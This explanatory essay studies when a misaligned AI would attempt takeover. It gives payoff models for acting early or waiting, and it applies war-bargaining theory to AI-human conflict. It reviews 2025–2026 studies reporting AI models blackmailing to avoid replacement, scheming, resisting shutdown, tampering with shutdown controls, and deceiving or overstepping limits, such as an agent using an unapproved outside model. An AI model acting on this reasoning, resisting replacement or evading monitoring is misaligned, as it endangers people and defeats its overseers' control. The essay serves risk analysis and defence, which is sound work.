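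An AI that waits may never get a better chance. The forum post *Wouldn’t weak AI agents provide warning?* imagines an AI at roughly 70 to 120 per cent of human ability, with a goal best served by destroying humanity. An attempt would probably fail, but the AI's developers may discard it after testing, and they are already working on more capable AIs that are unlikely to share its goal. The post concludes that such an AI should try while it can. This would not happen if AI capability jumped from, say, 25 to 300 per cent of human level, because no AI would have abilities in between.

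### A model of the choice

Suppose the AI can try to take over now or wait for one later opportunity. Winning is worth 1 to it and failing is worth 0. The choice then depends on four values:

- *p*, its chance of success now
- *q*, its chance of success later
- *s*, the chance that the AI or a like-minded successor lasts until then
- *N*, what it gets if its developer replaces it before it has tried

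Trying now is worth *p*. Waiting is worth *q* if the AI lasts and *N* if it doesn't, so the AI acts now if:

*p* > *sq* + (1 − *s*)*N*

The table uses invented numbers for an AI with a 10 per cent chance of success now and a 90 per cent chance later.

| *s* | *N* | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Choice | Chance that it takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.045 | Acts | 10% |
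| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Waits | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.235 | Waits | 4.5% |

An AI that will probably fail can therefore still be right to try, if it has almost no future otherwise. When *N* is 0, the break-even value of *s* is *p*/*q*, or about 0.11 here. But a small *N* is enough to change the decision. If *s* is 0.05, the AI should wait once *N* is above about 0.06. If *N* is at least as large as *p*, and *q* is larger than *N*, the AI does better to wait however likely its replacement is.

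An AI that waits can be more dangerous to people than one that acts early. Of the three AIs in the table, the one that acts early takes over in 10 per cent of cases, while the one with an even chance of surviving waits and takes over in 45 per cent. People are safest with an AI that they will probably replace and that does not much mind being replaced.

A real AI could reconsider its choice every month. Suppose it gets nothing if replaced, and its developer has a 20 per cent chance of replacing it in any given month. If one more month would raise its chance of success from 10 to 15 per cent, waiting gives it a 12 per cent chance overall (0.8 × 0.15), so it waits. Later, another month might only raise its chance from 60 to 66 per cent. Waiting would then give it about a 53 per cent chance, so it acts at 60 per cent. If the monthly risk of replacement were only 2 per cent, it would still wait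 at that point. It would act at 90 per cent if another month would only raise its chance to 91 per cent.

An AI at risk of being replaced would not wait until it was sure of winning. Its chance of success cannot rise above 100 per cent, so the gain from each extra month of waiting must eventually shrink, while the risk of replacement remains. Even a mostly patient AI might attempt a takeover that had a substantial chance of failing.

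### What the four values depend on

The AI's present chance of success depends on its abilities, what systems it can access, and how well people and other AIs are watching it. Its later chance depends on whether its abilities grow faster than the defences. An AI that expects the defences to improve faster has no reason to wait, so it should either act immediately or settle for whatever it can get without a takeover.

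The value of *s* depends mainly on the developer. Frequent new models lower it, and so does further training, because training can change the AI's goals. But an AI might be able to protect its goals. Carlsmith describes an AI that could manipulate its training to keep its values but could not escape or take over the world. It would have a high *s* and a low *p*, the combination that most favors waiting.

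*N*, how much the AI gets if it is replaced, depends on what it wants. An AI that wants a hospital to run well loses almost nothing if its successor runs the hospital equally well, but one that wants something no person or other AI cares about may lose everything. People could raise *N* by promising the AI something it values, provided it believes them.

Developers who replace models quickly give a misaligned AI less time to become dangerous but more reason to act now. If they keep a model running for years, it has less reason to hurry, but its eventual attempt may be much stronger. In the table, a low *s* is still better for people than a high one, but this benefit disappears once *p* is large enough. With a 50 per cent chance of success now, both of the AIs that get nothing if replaced would act at once, and each would succeed half the time.

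### When power-seeking is rational

The formula assumes that the AI weighs its options. Carlsmith sets out the necessary conditions for an AI to seek power for strategic reasons, and groups them under agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions are that the AI can make plans and choose between them, that this planning drives its behaviour, that it sticks to a plan long enough to carry it out, and that it considers plans for seizing power. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan for a coup without any such plan driving its behaviour. The motivation conditions are that the AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and that it cares about them over a long enough period to gain power and use it.

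Carlsmith thinks companies will probably meet most of these conditions on purpose, because they want AIs that can finish a week-long coding project or run a business. The time horizon of the AIs' goals is less certain. Helping a company grow over five years may require an AI to care somewhat about the future, but few customers need one that cares about the next million years.

An AI's incentive to attempt a takeover depends on how it feels about each possible result. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to leave her home and live under a false name. In Carlsmith's terms, whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life (satisfaction), wants the money (ambition), minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and wants to avoid prison (failure aversion).

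The timing formula accounts for satisfaction through *N* and measures everything relative to ambition by setting the value of victory at 1. It leaves out inhibition and treats failure as no worse than getting nothing, and both omissions may make early action look more attractive than it is. If failure had a value of −0.1 for the AI, perhaps because its developer would also delete every related model, an attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.01. Waiting with *s* at 0.05 and *N* at 0 is worth about 0.045, so the AI would now wait.

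These attitudes matter much less to an AI that could take over easily and in many ways, because it has little reason to fear failure and can look for a route that its inhibitions allow. Takeover then only has to be slightly better than the best peaceful alternative. The treacherous turn is therefore most convincing for very strong AIs. For weaker AIs, Carlsmith considers it much less clear that the incentives favour seeking power.

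Even an easy takeover might not be worth attempting. As AIs become more capable, they might also get more of what they want by lawful means, such as earning money. An AI that could get 97 per cent of what it wants peacefully would have no reason to attempt a takeover with a 95 per cent chance of success. But this argument holds only if the AI's goals are limited, or if people are willing to let it have that much.

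### Risk aversion, short horizons and mistakes

A risk-averse AI prefers a small certain gain to a gamble with the same average result. Suppose an AI facing replacement is sure to receive 4 per cent of the world's resources if it never rebels. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, *N* is 0.04. With *s* at 0.05, waiting is worth 0.083, so the AI tries to take over. If it instead values resources by the square root of its share, *N* is 0.2 and the AI waits.

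Risk aversion gives an AI a reason to hold back only if it would still get something after being replaced. If it would get nothing, acting now and waiting are both gambles between winning everything and getting nothing, so even a very cautious AI would choose the one with the better odds.

An AI with a very short time horizon has no reason to seek power, as with the AI that only wants to deliver a coffee. A slightly longer horizon could make an AI too impatient to wait for a better chance of winning. The AI in the table with an even chance of lasting originally waited. If it values a victory next year at only a fifth of a victory today, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.09, which is less than acting now is worth, so it acts now. Developers who shorten an AI's horizon may therefore need to shorten it a lot.

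An AI could also misjudge its chances. It may not know about some of the defences, or it may be good at planning in general but bad at predicting how training will change its goals. It could err in either direction, but overestimates are more likely to lead to early attempts, so the first AIs to attempt a takeover would be unusually overconfident. They might still succeed. Suppose that 1,000 unrelated AIs each have a 1 per cent chance of taking over, and that 20 of them wrongly believe the chance is high enough to try. If their attempts are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

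### Rivals and successors

Rivals with different aims can give a misaligned AI a reason to hurry, as in Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs". Suppose each of four rivals has an independent 30 per cent chance of ruining the AI's later opportunity, by taking over first or by alarming people into tightening security. The AI's chance of keeping that opportunity is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. That is still high enough to justify waiting in the example with *p* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.9. With ten such rivals, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, so the AI acts now.

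Successors with similar aims have the opposite effect. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might accept its own termination if it expected its developers to give the next AI much the same goal. It would then have a high *s* even if the developers were certain to delete it.

Sources disagree about whether an AI's successors will share its aims. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* suggests that developers could easily prevent this by modestly changing each model's structure and the random numbers used to start its training. It argues that the goals that emerge from training will probably be fairly chaotic. Carlsmith warns that similar training could make even rival companies' AIs behave alike, and thinks misalignment may well be correlated across generations too. But AIs can be misaligned in the same way without sharing a goal. If every copy of a model wants power for itself, an old copy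 is no better off when a successor wins than when an unrelated AI does.

An AI might prefer to wait even if its replacement's aims only partly matched its own. Suppose the AI with a 5 per cent chance of lasting would be replaced by one with partly similar aims and a 90 per cent chance of eventually taking over. The old AI should wait if it values the replacement's victory at just 7 per cent of its own. To prevent this kind of patience, developers would have to make successive models' aims very different, or make the models believe that they are.

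### Tests of success and replacement

If today's models reasoned according to the formula, they should misbehave more often when misbehaviour is likely to work, when they are about to be replaced, and when they gain little by obeying. Researchers have tested each of these predictions, though with far less at stake than control of the world.

In the best-known test, emails told Claude Opus 4 that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model often attempted blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the set-up from the report that accompanied Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic then ran related tests on 16 models from several companies.

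Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025, reports that models preferred ethical methods when these were available, but consistently chose harm over failure when the scenario gave them no other way to reach their goals. The paper's blackmail test combines a threat, a tempting opportunity and a lack of alternatives, so its basic result cannot show how much each one mattered.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such influences. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, they independently varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and measured how each feature changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that broke norms or went against what people intended.

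One feature that varied was whether misbehaviour would work. For instance, an AI could fail to send an email its user had requested, but in one version this was pointless because the user's calendar showed a meeting with the recipient later that day. Whether misbehaviour would work made only a small difference to the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models are not strongly driven by consequences, but they warn that the cues were often subtle and that they did not systematically check whether the models understood them.

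Threats of replacement increased misbehaviour on average, but the effect was inconsistent. A comparison within the study suggests that the threat of replacement had no special effect compared with other decisions against the AI. In three versions of one scenario, an AI chose which workplace messages to show a chief executive and could suppress one that was bad for the AI. Across all models, the AI suppressed 5.6 per cent of messages that recommended discontinuing it, 5.1 per cent of those that recommended cancelling improvements to it, and 5.0 per cent of those that recommended cancelling its wider rollout. These figures are raw totals, and the mix of samples differed slightly between versions, so the small differences are weak evidence.

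A stated goal and a conflict between that goal and people's goals had larger effects, each changing the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5, according to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*. But some of the behaviour counted as misbehaviour may have been harmless. In one scenario, recent Claude models often asked a user to clarify a request before sending an email, and the study counted the delay as unsanctioned. When Järviniemi and colleagues removed four ambiguous scenarios, the effects of goals and conflicts became much smaller for the more capable models.

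In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) also found that goals increased scheming more than threats did. They tested five AI agents on 400 workplace scenarios. With no special goal or pressure, the agents schemed in 22 to 32 per cent of cases. Adding pressure, such as a warning that the agent would lose its job, raised this by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Giving the agent a long-term goal, such as securing its own continued use, raised the rate to between 74 and 81 per cent in four models, and adding pressure to the goal had little further effect.

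These rates are much too high to use as estimates of ordinary behaviour. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed after receiving both a long-term goal and a hint. Their automated judge agreed with human reviewers in only 83 per cent of a checked sample. It missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were identical, as they would be if it had labelled every case in the sample as scheming. The comparison between goals and threats is more useful than the rates themselves, because the rates for both came from the same scenarios and judge.

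The formula also implies that monitoring should discourage misbehaviour by lowering its chance of success. Yet when Ruan and colleagues told agents that people were watching their actions but not their reasoning, scheming rose by about five percentage points in three models. One explanation they suggest is that the warning drew attention to the conflict. If so, the models were responding more to what the scenario seemed to be about than to their chance of success.

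The clearest support for any part of the formula comes from a test of what models do when the honest way to complete a task fails. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official method and a useful shortcut. In one task, an agent had to finish its analysis before the company shut down the virtual computer it was using, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls to gain time. Most versions prohibited the shortcut.

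The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. When the official method could not work, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Blocking the official method resembles lowering *N* in the formula, because obedience no longer achieves the model's goal. But the shortcut served an assigned task, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not take it as proof of strategic planning against people.

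### What small tests can show

These experiments suggest that current models respond more reliably to goals and available methods than to their chances of success. That makes these models less likely to attempt a carefully timed treacherous turn, but no less likely to misbehave early, since a model that gives little weight to its odds might try things that have almost no chance of working.

The step from misbehaving in an office to attempting a takeover is large. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a test in which models answered a series of questions and learned partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions. The paper accepts that some models may resist shutdown in some situations, but distinguishes this from the claim that future models will resist when doing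 so would cause an existential catastrophe. It also argues that most results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

A low rate of misbehaviour is difficult to interpret too. *From 8B to frontier* reran some of Anthropic's scenarios 100 times in each condition. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs has a 37 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour in 100 runs. More runs would reduce that chance, but they would not distinguish a harmless model from one that behaved well because it recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models often suspected or recognised that they were being tested.

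A high rate of harmful behavior in an artificial scenario can overstate the real risk. *What can be learned from scary demos?* argues that a demonstration is informative about real use only if similar situations are common enough. A model might do something harmful in a strange situation that never occurs outside the laboratory. But if one conversation in a million resembled the test, a model that held a billion conversations would meet that situation about a thousand times.

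The broader research has the same weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception. It rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it cannot establish how current models behave.

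Researchers may be unable to responsibly make tests of the most dangerous abilities more realistic, because the most realistic test of whether an AI would take over is to let it try. They can still measure how an AI's behaviour changes as it becomes more likely to succeed or closer to being replaced. A model that misbehaved only when it was likely to succeed would be worrying even if its average rate of misbehaviour was low. Developers have reason to repeat these tests as they train AIs to pursue goals over longer periods, since that training could teach the planning and patience that a treacherous turn requires.

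## Contested takeovers: fighting, stalemate and bargaining

If an AI acts before it is sure of winning, people may be able to resist it but not quickly defeat it. The result would be a contested takeover, in which both sides can do serious damage and nobody knows for some time who will win. Many wars between states are like this, and political scientists have long asked why states fight them instead of agreeing on terms.

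In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies their answers to AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to negotiate with people than people have to negotiate with ants. A commenter on a forum post introducing the paper doubts that bargaining matters at all, because an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane than a conflict with a rival. The objection is fair if the AI is strong enough to ignore people, but not if people can still hurt it.

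### Why both sides could gain from a deal

Political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Both would therefore do better to agree in advance on roughly the result they expect from fighting, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

Suppose an AI and humans are in dispute over something they could divide, such as control of the world's resources. The AI would win all of it with probability *p*. Fighting would cost the AI *a* and humans *h*, measured as shares of what is at stake. War is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. Both prefer any deal that gives the AI a share *x* in this range:

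*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*

If an AI has a 0.3 probability of winning a war with humans over a prize worth 1, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1 and humans' by 0.2, the expected payoff from war is 0.2 for the AI and 0.5 for humans. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.5 would leave both sides better off than war. At 0.35, for example, each side gets 0.15 more than it could expect from fighting.

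Either side could get the better deal within this range. If the AI can make a final demand that humans must accept or reject, it will ask for just under 0.5 of what is in dispute. Humans could therefore give up almost half to keep the peace, even though the AI would probably lose a war.

The formula assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all national leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception, but it might not be true of an AI. Suppose an AI cares mainly about total control and values a share of the world at the cube of its size. Half the world is then worth only an eighth as much to it as the whole. The AI would need more than 58 per cent of the world to give up a war it values at 0.2, and humans would rather fight than concede that much.

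Some things also seem impossible to divide, such as control over how the next AI model is trained. Fearon replies that the two sides could usually take turns, or one could compensate the other with something else. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are problems of trust. For example, taking turns at training the next model would fail because whoever went first could train it to be loyal to them.

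### Hidden strength

The AI may know more about its strength than humans do. Suppose humans think there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI is weak and would win with probability 0.3, and a 30 per cent chance that it is strong and would win with probability 0.6. The costs of fighting are the same as before. A weak AI would accept anything above 0.2, while a strong one would insist on at least 0.5.

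If humans offer slightly more than 0.5, they avoid war and keep about half. If they offer slightly more than 0.2, they keep about 0.8 when the AI is weak but have to fight when it is strong, and a war is worth only 0.2 to them. The low offer gives them 0.62 on average, so they do better to make it and accept a 30 per cent chance of war.

Asking the AI how strong it is would not help, because a weak AI would also claim to be strong. A strong AI could prove its strength, perhaps by shutting down a port, but people might then repair the weakness it had used. Fearon describes Japan facing this difficulty in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not have corrected the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

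The sides can also fail to agree because each is too confident. If the AI thinks it would win with probability 0.6 and humans put that probability at 0.2, the AI will demand more than 0.5 and humans will concede at most 0.4. In general, no deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined cost of fighting.

Goldstein expects large gaps between the two sides' estimates of who would win. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and some weapons that kill people would not harm an AI. Many people also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and may see no need to offer them anything. But Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone does not prevent a deal, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way.

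Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of winning during a crisis because the other side stood firm. If secret information were the main reason the two sides disagreed about their strength, this should have happened often. Goldstein points out that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and such differences could therefore matter more than secret information.

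### Promises and shifting power

Even if both sides agree about their chances of winning, each has to trust the other to keep the deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can safely believe the other's promise without a sheriff to enforce it.

Surprise would be valuable in a conflict fought partly through computer networks. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.5 if it strikes first but only 0.15 if humans do. The AI will refrain from attacking only if it gets a share of at least 0.4, and humans will refrain only if the AI gets at most 0.35. No division satisfies both, so at least one side would have a reason to break any deal. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself, but a large advantage from striking first leaves fewer workable deals and makes every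 other obstacle to agreement harder to overcome.

AI progress creates a further problem because it may shift the balance of power after the deal. Suppose humans and an AI divide the same prize in each of two years. If they fought today, the AI would win with probability 0.3, and the war would reduce humans' payoff by 0.2 of one year's prize. The winner would take the whole prize in both years, so humans' expected payoff from fighting now is 2 × 0.7 − 0.2, or 1.2 times one year's prize.

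If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 0.5 next year, it can then demand nearly 0.7 of the prize, leaving humans with about 0.3. It can still avoid a war now by giving humans the whole prize this year, since their total of 1.3 would exceed the 1.2 they expect from attacking. But if its chance will rise to 0.9, it can take everything next year. Humans can then get at most 1 from any deal made now, so they do better to attack.

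In this example, humans attack because they expect peace on bad terms later, not because they expect the AI to start a war. The AI might sincerely promise moderation, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, and Finnish leaders refused partly because they feared he would use them to press for more. Humans would face a similar problem if an AI asked for its own data centre or for permission to improve itself, and so would an AI if humans asked it to accept an off switch. Small, gradual concessions may be safer, since Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest concession causes a sudden jump in power. Goldstein expects such jumps with AI because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. He suggests capping increases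 in AI capability to make deals easier to keep.

### Keeping a war limited

If talks fail, the two sides might still avoid destroying each other. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice for each side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

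To limit fighting, human enemies have often relied on obvious boundaries, such as a river or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These boundaries work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein considers artificial substitutes. One, adapted from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, is a published list that matches each human city to a computing cluster that could be destroyed in exchange for it. Another is to give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. The territory would give people something to threaten, but it would also give the AIs a base from which to grow stronger.

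### Whether trade would keep the peace

Some people expect AIs to prefer trade to violence for the same reasons most humans do. Almost everyone lives among people who do not fully share their values, yet hardly anyone tries to conquer the world. An AI could likewise buy what it wants or campaign for its goals without risking its own destruction.

The comparison with humans assumes a rough balance of power. No individual is stronger than the police and the army, but a group of AIs might be. Peaceful methods can also be harmful. For example, AIs could lobby for a law that lets factories release unlimited waste heat, then build enough factories to boil the oceans, which would kill people without any fighting.

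Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes AIs and humans towards conflict. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI therefore expects its owner to shut it down or reprogram it, so it has reason to resist. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it already expects treatment as bad as any punishment. In their model, each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

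Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's "AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract promising not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But they could make billions of small bargains. A laboratory might give an AI computing time for its own projects in exchange for a cancer treatment. Courts could enforce bargains of this size, and each one would give both sides more reason to keep the other around.

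Suppose attacking now is worth 0.2 to an AI, as in the first example. Trade with humans brings it 0.05 a year, and it values each year nine-tenths as much as the one before. The trade is worth 0.5 in total, so the AI does better by staying at peace. If human work loses most of its value and trade brings only 0.01 a year, the total falls to 0.1 and the AI does better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think. Even if AIs were better at every task, they might leave some tasks to humans and spend their own time on more valuable ones. This principle, known in economics as comparative advantage, explains why an AI might hire people, but not why it would leave them the land and energy they live on if it could take both.

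The argument depends heavily on the size of the gains from trade, as Fearon's gunslinger example illustrates. Repeated dealings do not make cooperation safe if each side would most like to kill the other, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. Trade has to be valuable enough that each would rather have the other alive. That condition could hold for years and then fail as AIs became stronger or needed people less. AIs could also spend their earnings on becoming stronger, so it matters when they receive such rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still arise, and see these rights as a foundation for laws that would impose duties on AIs directly.

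### Deals with early schemers

Proposals from 2025 for deals with early scheming AIs concern AIs still too weak to have a good chance of winning. A company or government could promise a reward to any misaligned AI that turns itself in, such as computing time or a place to keep running after the company replaces it. Researchers could then study how the AI's training went wrong and check related models for the same problem. A confession might also alert governments to the danger.

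The offer needed to dissuade an AI from attempting a takeover would depend on what the AI wanted. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of taking over and expects to get nothing otherwise. If it wants only to keep running, a few servers and a reliable electricity supply might be enough. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, it would want more than 2 per cent of the world's resources, which no company could credibly promise.

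Such an AI would have good reason to doubt the offer. It has no legal right to the reward, and a frightened public might demand that the company delete it as soon as it confessed. Developers also test models in invented situations, so a genuine offer could look like another test. A company could make its promises more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee and never using false offers of this kind in tests.

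The company would also have to check the confession. An AI might invent a hidden aim to collect the reward, or because it thought researchers wanted to hear about one. Rewarding evidence would be safer than rewarding an admission. For example, the AI might reveal a security hole it had left in the company's software, or complete a task it had pretended it could not do.

### How fighting might start and spread

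*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a model called LLM-X flees its developer. Several employees warn the public, and commentators soon speak of a war against a rogue network of its copies. LLM-X flees because it has decided that designing a successor is too risky, since it would have to solve the alignment problem in secret to make sure the successor shared its goals. If it could solve that problem easily, it might stay hidden and build something much stronger without a contest.

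In 2024 METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents run outside anyone's control, acquire money and computing power, and use them to make more copies. Such a population grows only if the agents copy themselves faster than people can find and remove them. If copying adds 30 per cent to the population each month and people then shut down 20 per cent of the total, the population grows by about 60 per cent in a year. If people shut down 25 per cent instead, it shrinks by about a quarter. A small improvement in detection can therefore determine whether the copies spread or slowly disappear.

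A conflict could also grow out of a dispute over work. Goldstein suggests that AIs might begin with strikes at the companies that use them, then pool money for shared projects, and later set up forces to protect one another. They might win a civil war in a state with weak institutions and gain a government of their own. That would be a partial takeover and might lead to wars with other states. This path would require many AIs to coordinate over a long time while people could see much of what they were doing.

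### RAND's exercise

RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents required participants to respond to an attack before they knew who was behind it. Smith and colleagues ran four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

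Participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so a mistake in the first few days could drive away the partner they needed most. They also identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

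All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they did not know which ones to choose or whether the government could shut them down. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted backup systems for essential services and some way to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups discussed how to communicate with the public and disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

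The exercise is better evidence about what officials would need than about who would win. Its designers decided in advance how far the AI had spread, and nobody played the AI or judged whether the proposed responses would have worked. The mix of participants also varied, from mostly junior analysts in the third session (nine of 12) to only current or former officials in the fourth. Because the AI was silent, participants could not try to bargain with it, but they said they needed to understand its motives and psychology before they could communicate with it.

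*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme countermeasures: setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. A single state could in principle attempt any of them quickly. According to the news site Vox, all three have mixed chances of success and carry a serious risk of collateral damage.

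That damage would weaken humans in negotiations as well as in the fighting. In the first example, a war would do 0.2 of damage to humans, and they would concede up to 0.5 to avoid it. If their only way to fight were to shut down the internet, and this raised the damage to 0.4 without improving their chances, they would concede up to 0.7. Backup systems for food, hospitals and payments would reduce the damage, so an AI could extract less by threatening war.

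### Conquest and insurgency

European conquest is the usual analogy for a takeover by a small but technologically superior force. It helps explain why people might not unite against AI. Local rulers could often see that Europeans were a threat, but some still invited them in to help win a war against a neighbour. The neighbour then needed European allies of its own. Similarly, the United States and China might give AIs more military power because each feared the other's AIs.

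The analogy also suggests that the losing side need not go extinct. Native Americans kept some land and rights in the United States, partly because some settlers objected to taking everything and partly because the remaining land was not worth further fighting. Other minorities also had reason to defend the laws that protected Native Americans, because those laws protected them too. But AIs might have no moral objection to taking everything, and fighting people would become easier as AIs grew stronger. Other AIs would defend human rights out of self-interest only if they feared losing their own rights next, and they might not fear this if they found it easy to distinguish between AIs and humans.

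An AI takeover would differ from the European conquest of the Americas in how the conflict starts. Humans create AIs, choose their training and own the computers they run on, so they have opportunities to prevent a conflict that were not available to Montezuma. But AIs could also move faster than the Europeans, whose conquest took centuries and who could not copy a trained soldier in minutes. Imported diseases also killed a large part of the indigenous population, so the conquests do not show what better weapons and planning could have achieved alone.

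An insurgency is a better comparison for a network of rogue copies. Insurgents survive against a stronger army by hiding among civilians, and the copies could hide among the ordinary programs on rented servers. In both cases, the government may be able to destroy the enemy only by harming many of the people it is trying to protect, so a stalemate could last for years.

But insurgents need food, recruits and usually some public support, while rogue AIs need electricity, chips and money. A government could cut off some of the AIs' supplies without winning anybody's loyalty. Killing insurgents reduces their number until they find new recruits, whereas one surviving copy of an AI could replace thousands of destroyed copies if it found enough computers. The copies also share weaknesses, so a method that detects one may detect nearly all. Political concessions sometimes end an insurgency, but they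 might do nothing to satisfy an AI whose goals have little to do with how people govern themselves.

### AIs on several sides

In both analogies, AIs are on one side and humans on the other, but governments would probably use AIs to fight a rogue AI, and AIs from different companies might fight each other. If each company's model formed its own faction, humans might be one of the weaker parties.

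A weak party can have bargaining power when the others are evenly matched. Suppose two AI factions each hold 45 per cent of the world's power, humans hold 10 per cent, and any alliance with more than half can win. Either faction could win with human help, so both have a reason to offer humans good terms. If one faction grows to 55 per cent, it no longer needs human help. The two factions could also divide the world between themselves from the start and leave humans out.

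AIs might find it easier to make such deals with one another than with people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* builds on a branch of game theory in which programs can base their decisions on one another's code. An AI that could inspect a rival's code might be able to verify a promise that humans would have to trust. Verifiable promises could prevent a war between AIs, but they would also remove the rivalry that made humans useful as allies.

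## Unauthorised AI activity inside companies: the evidence from 2026

Nobody has yet fought or bargained with an AI that wanted power, so accounts of a contested takeover depend on analogies and invented numbers. There is better evidence about unauthorised actions by AI agents, which happened at several companies during 2026. Outside researchers studied some of these cases closely. None of the agents was close to being able to take over the world, but the cases show what weaker agents can achieve, how they work together and how people respond.

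### METR's assessment of four companies

Early in 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers 16 February to 16 March.

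According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

The motive was mostly a strong drive to finish tasks. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to succeed or appear to succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular AI model to help solve a problem. The account it had to use had run out of credit, so it found a free model online and used that instead. Most agents work under a limit on computing power, so an agent determined to finish its task has a reason to take more. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term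 power.

AI agents' opportunities to act without authorisation depended on each company's safeguards. Agents often had the same permissions as the employee who started them. Monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but some were better than others.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

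### Starting a deployment and keeping it going

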